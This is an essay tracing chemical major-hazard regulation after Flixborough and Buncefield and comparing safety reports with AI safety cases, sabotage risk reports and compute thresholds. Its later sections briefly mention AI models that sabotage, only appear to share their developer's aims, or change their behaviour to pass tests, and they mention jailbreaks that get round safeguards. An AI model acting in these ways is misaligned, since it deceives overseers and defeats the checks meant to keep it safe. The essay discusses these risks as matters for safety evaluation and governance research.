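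The operator of a new site had to send one report before construction and another before operation to the competent authority, which consists of HSE and an environmental regulator acting together. The operator could not begin either stage until it had received the authority's conclusions. Operators had to review their reports at least every five years, compared with three under CIMAH, and sooner if new facts emerged or if they planned a significant change to the plant or its safety management. The authority had to prohibit operation if it found the safety measures seriously deficient.

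Britton and Welsh both stress that, under COMAH, a site's continued operation still did not depend on the authority accepting its safety report. Assessors worked mainly from documents and examined only selected parts in detail. They normally visited only if they suspected a serious deficiency, and left most checking to inspections over the next five years. An operator could therefore submit a convincing but inaccurate report and run the site for some time before anyone checked the report against the site. In Ireland, which implements the same European law, the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) goes further by giving inspectors criteria for accepting a report and allowing them to reject one that is seriously deficient.

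*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* kept this structure. They list more reasons for a review, including a major accident at the site and lessons from near misses. They also require operators of "new" establishments to wait for the authority's conclusions before making a modification that changes the stock of dangerous substances. Sites whose legal tier changes because of the modification also count as "new". An existing plant in Nypro's position would normally have to revise its report and send in the changes before installing a bypass, but would not have to wait for a reply.

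Early experience suggests that operators often did not revise their reports when their plants changed. Beals (2004), who worked for HSE, wrote in *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* that the competent authority had received far fewer revisions than it expected. Many operators wrongly believed that they had to resubmit the whole report every five years. Beals thought operators were probably reviewing their underlying risk assessments but not updating their reports with the results. The authority wanted operators to keep a "living" safety report, which they would revise as the plant changed, and use the five-year review to catch small changes that had added up.

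### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire was a top-tier COMAH site when it exploded on 11 December 2005. A pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol when the gauge stuck at 3.05 am. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow when the petrol rose too high also failed. More than 250,000 litres overflowed, and the vapour exploded just after 6 am. Nobody died, but the explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire burned for five days.

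The operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, was a joint venture between Total and Chevron with a board of directors but no employees. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) reports that a contractor wrote the company's safety report and that the board, which met only twice a year, never scrutinised it. When investigators compared the report with the site, they found that parts of it were "aspirational" and did not reflect real conditions. For example, the report stated that the site complied with industry codes. Those codes required joints in the walls meant to contain spilled fuel to be leakproof and fire resistant, but the joints at the site were neither, and staff had seen some of them leak.

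The report also required a management of change review whenever staff replaced critical equipment. Nobody considered one when contractors fitted a new high-level switch to Tank 912 in July 2004. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off, which meant the lever could drop and disable the switch. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, a review would typically have considered whether the new equipment needed different testing procedures. This might have revealed what the padlock was for, though the reviewers would probably have had to ask the manufacturer. The case also shows a weakness in exempting like-for-like replacements from review, since swapping one switch for another can easily seem to qualify.

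Other changes at Buncefield were more gradual. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came when a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. The increase left supervisors with more work and less spare tank space. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion, but staff did not record this in the defects log. Independent auditors had checked whether safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them.

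A court later convicted the operator of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, and fined it £1 million for that offence. Much less is public about how the regulator performed. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of workshop notes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, records that HSE had still not finished assessing the safety report more than two years after receiving it. The notes have a question mark beside that figure, so they are weak evidence of the delay. SHP's *Undisclosed Buncefield report should be made public, says lawyer* (2011) describes an unpublished 77-page review of the regulator's policies and procedures, with 38 recommendations. Roy Tozer, the lawyer calling for its release, had represented Total, which had an interest in drawing attention to the regulator's role.

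The operator at Buncefield had not followed the commitments in its own safety report. The accident shows that an operator can satisfy the duty to submit a report without making the site match it, but not that safety reports are useless. The safety consultant Andrew Hopkins told The Chemical Engineer in 2024 that accidents continue because companies spend too little on complying with their safety cases and regulators lack the resources to check. He added that few directors can judge compliance themselves, and that they rely on assurances from subordinates who are under pressure to gloss over problems.

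### Do safety reports and safety cases reduce accidents?

Major accidents are too rare for accident counts to show quickly whether safety reports work. Suppose that, without safety reports, the top-tier sites together would average one accident on the scale of Buncefield every ten years, and that the reports halved this rate. Over 20 years we would then expect one accident instead of two. But if accidents happened independently, there would still be about a 26% chance of two or more with the reports, and about a 41% chance of one or none without them, so 20 years of counts could not reliably show whether the reports had halved the rate or had no effect.

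Researchers have therefore relied largely on other measures. Wilkinson cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study of the costs and benefits of the offshore safety case regulations. It found "a positive impact on safety", in particular greater awareness of risk, better safety management and better-targeted spending. A follow-up in 1999 was also favourable. These changes could plausibly reduce accidents, but the findings he quotes do not include a measured fall in accidents. He also reports that managers and most workers at hazardous installations thought safety cases had been very successful, though he accepts that such opinions do not settle the question.

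His more concrete evidence comes from individual installations. While preparing a safety case, one offshore operator discovered long stretches of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million correcting this. Some operators found while writing COMAH reports that they could keep smaller stocks of dangerous substances. These examples support his view that the main benefit comes from preparing a case, not from the document. If so, the board at Buncefield lost much of that benefit when it left the work to a contractor and never examined the result.

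Wilkinson also describes a numerical risk assessment that wrongly suggested a gas platform needed no modifications, even though its main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters. Engineers disagreed, and the platform got stronger blast walls and pipe supports and an automatic pressure-release system.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that there was little evidence that they work, and that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thought they should look for ways the system could be unsafe. The main defence against this criticism, which appears in Wilkinson's account from nine years earlier, is that a competent and independent regulator challenges the operator's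 analysis. The history of CIMAH gives this defence some support, because HSE's assessors noticed that companies were dismissing severe accidents too easily, and most later reports improved.

But a regulator cannot correct an operator's assumption if it shares that assumption. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007) found that the worst accident anyone had assessed for the site was a fire in a single tank. Before 2005, people had not regarded a massive vapour cloud explosion at a tank farm as a credible risk, even though a vapour cloud explosion had destroyed the Flixborough plant. They had some reason for this, since research after Flixborough had suggested that such clouds usually produce low pressures unless pipes and other obstacles speed up the flame. The competent authority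 later wrote that nobody could reasonably have anticipated how severe the Buncefield explosion would be.

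## The precedent in the debate on AI safety cases, 2023–2026

Writers who want AI developers to produce safety cases usually point to safety-critical industries in general, and few seem to mention Flixborough, the CIMAH Regulations or the Seveso Directive. Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looked for lessons in the regulation of medicines, food, finance, transport and energy, but not chemical plants, and warned that "there is no perfect analogue for AI". *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) names Flixborough, but only in a list of industrial accidents, and its subject is software that predicts rare faults in chemical plants.

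### Two accounts of where safety cases came from

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that a system was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as an alternative.

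Flixborough falls within those decades but fits this account only in part. Good rules for the pipework already existed, but Nypro's engineers did not consult them, so the accident was not a failure of the rules. The argument for making operators analyse their own hazards came from the ACMH, which looked at large plants in general, and from the Robens principle that those who create risks should control them.

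In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York start the history earlier, dating the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. If they are right, later accidents can explain why safety cases spread but not how they began. The safety consultancy Risktec combines the two accounts in *Regulatory reform*, writing that the nuclear industry already had the concept and that Flixborough and Seveso led to the later laws on major accidents. The 1965 date is not certain, because Wilkinson's account leaves open when nuclear licences began to require a safety case.

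Buhl and colleagues also cite the COMAH Regulations 2015 as an example of rules that require a regulator to approve a safety case before licensing a facility. This overstates what COMAH requires, since a site can keep running without the competent authority's acceptance. The mistake matters because COMAH, which covers onshore chemical sites, is the regime that traces back to Flixborough. Nuclear power and offshore oil are better precedents for requiring a regulator to approve AI safety cases.

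### An example of an AI safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these parts with an imaginary model that has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developer trained it with 10²⁶ computing operations and offers it online to anyone with a free account. Buhl and colleagues do not claim their sketch would be adequate for a real system.

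The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it, and states the assumptions the case depends on. The objective is a less than 10⁻⁷ chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer makes an "inability" argument, which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim down into capability "red lines" and argues that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, expert advice on where to draw the red lines, test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities.

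A risk of 10⁻⁷ a year means one such event every ten million years on average, so nobody could confirm it by watching the model. If events happened at random at a constant rate, a developer would need about 30 million years without one to be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit. Chemical engineers also estimate the risk of very rare accidents, but they can work from the failure rates of components such as valves and pumps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety arguments based on understanding each component do not fully work for large neural networks, because nobody can yet explain their internal mechanisms at that level. An AI safety case therefore depends heavily on the argument that connects test results to real harm.

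The inability argument will also stop working if models become capable enough to cross the red lines, which Buhl and colleagues expect to happen if progress continues. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified it. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought no well-established methods existed to support any of these arguments.

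### When a change requires a new case

The example allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. It also allows for extra training that uses up to 10% of the original pre-training compute (the number of operations in the main training run). Beyond these limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

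Governments have considered other limits on extra training. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had proposed a limit for companies that modify someone else's model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes another in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. The three limits apply to the imaginary model as follows.

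| Limit | Extra training (operations) | Share of original training | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office proposal | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | The company making the change takes on a provider's duties |
| Buhl and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10% | The developer writes a new safety case |
| Senate Bill 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 30% | The law treats the result as a separate model |

The limits serve different purposes, but the highest is nine times the lowest, which suggests there is no agreement on how much training makes a model different enough to assess again.

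Under management of change, staff register even small changes unless they are like-for-like replacements. A limit on extra training, by contrast, lets a developer make changes below that limit without a new safety case. The Flixborough bypass was a quick job, so a limit based on cost or effort would probably not have covered it.

Changes to AI models that take little compute can matter too. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning (further training on more specific data) usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer could therefore stay well below the 10% limit and still produce a much more capable model. The allowance for a year's improvement might catch this, but only if the developer keeps testing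 the model and comparing the results with its forecast.

In addition to these allowances, Buhl and colleagues want each safety case to list the changes that would require an update, which might include fine-tuning or wider access. They also suggest updating the case when someone finds a new "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. This is closer to management of change, although someone still has to notice that a change is on the list.

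### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers have departed too far from established methods. Those researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in safety-critical industries, but this precedent does not support any AI safety case that leaves out the techniques those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a model. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers rely on sound decisions throughout development as well as on a plane not crashing in tests. For an AI model, those decisions would include which training data and methods to use.

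Feakins and colleagues also find fault with particular papers. One published safety case gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another early paper, by Joshua Clymer and others, counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a model's goals would count as a hazard before it could do harm on that scale.

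Clymer's paper also suggests that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This criticism is weaker, because the ministry's decision does not show that risk cases would fail for AI, and their purpose matches Leveson's advice to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

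The complaint about deployment applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to start a safety case when planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. They make a stronger point about a paper by Benjamin Hilton and others, which they read as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable models. They suggest a safe organisation may instead matter more as models become more capable. Flixborough gives this some support, because the vacant works engineer's post contributed to a failure that good written standards could have prevented.

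The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has published several partial safety cases, had already accepted that the field was immature. In 2024 it wrote that frontier AI suffered from a "lack of established theory and practice" compared with industries that already used safety cases. In a later post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI staff Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Both statements came before the York paper, so they do not answer its criticisms of method, but they show that AISI presented its examples as research and not as proof that any model was safe.

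Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, which covers the danger of a model that only appears to share its developer's aims and the danger of a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the developer has to describe its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is more complete, but its evidence comes from existing AI research and has the same gaps.

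### What developers submit now

In January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), frontier AI companies had yet to publish a safety case. That October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published something close to one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. It also released an internal review and an outside one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR see unredacted drafts.

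METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the second. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

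A report can fail to support a true conclusion, so METR's finding alone does not show that the risk was high. HSE had the same difficulty with companies that had done more analysis than their CIMAH reports showed.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Anthropic also disclosed lapses of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several, including a case of unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Such disclosures can make a report useful even if its argument is weak. HSE's inspectors made similar use of the weaknesses they found in CIMAH reports.

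HSE could inspect a site and use legal powers if it found a problem, whereas METR depends on the developer for access and can only publish its criticisms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for others to verify their claims.

The EU gives its regulator more power. As Heim and Koessler explain, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also asks signatories to send the AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider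 its risks acceptable. This report is therefore more like a COMAH safety report than the mainly descriptive reports under CIMAH.

A provider does not need the Commission to accept this report before releasing the model, but the Commission can act if it is dissatisfied. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. COMAH gives its authority similar powers, but the operator of a new chemical site, unlike an AI provider, must wait for the authority's conclusions before starting up.

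### How far the analogy holds

AI writers mostly compare models with industrial systems in general terms, so the links to Flixborough itself are inferences from the two histories.

Compute thresholds have the clearest parallel in the chemical rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as common in almost every area of policy but still at an early stage in AI. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, not which safeguards they need. British and European regulators used quantities of dangerous substances in much the same way. Such a filter can miss dangerous plants, perhaps including Nypro's.

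However, a tonne of butane is as flammable now as it was in 1982, while developers keep getting more from the same amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model three years later with about 6 × 10²³ operations, well below the EU threshold. The Seveso Directive also set different thresholds for different substances, whereas the AI Act's presumption uses one figure for all general-purpose models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a departure from its original focus on how people use a system.

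The analogy is weaker on technical standards, because Nypro's engineers could have looked up how to support and test the bypass, while AI developers have much less to look up. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Barrell found that some chemical companies also relied on informal discussion, but they could have used guide words or fault trees. A bellows also cannot change its behaviour to pass a test, whereas Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may do so.

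Buhl and colleagues see the lack of standards as a reason to use safety cases. If experts do not know which precautions will work, a regulator cannot write good detailed rules, but a safety case lets developers choose and justify their methods. This is a good argument against relying on fixed rules, but it does not show that the resulting safety cases would be sound. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and they stress the need for competent reviewers.

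A chemical plant also has a fixed location, so its operator can count the people nearby and estimate how far a cloud might spread. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that many AI risks depend on how a particular system works in use, not on the underlying model's capabilities. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every possible use of a widely available model, and suggest that developers may need to write safety cases for narrower uses. Even then, Lee and colleagues point out, a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Nypro owned its plant and installed the bypass itself, so it could have reviewed the change. A hospital using an AI supplier's model might have to revise its safety case because of a change it did not make and may not know about.

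Less evidence supports a parallel between Nypro's hurry to restart and the pressure on AI developers to release models. HSE notes that the explosion happened during start-up, when staff had to make critical decisions under operational stress. AI companies compete to release models, but competition alone does not show that a company has weakened a safety check to meet a deadline. The lapses that Mowshowitz lists could have had other causes. The Court of Inquiry did not find that Nypro had knowingly put production before safety either, though it thought a few days' delay would probably have given someone time to notice the danger.
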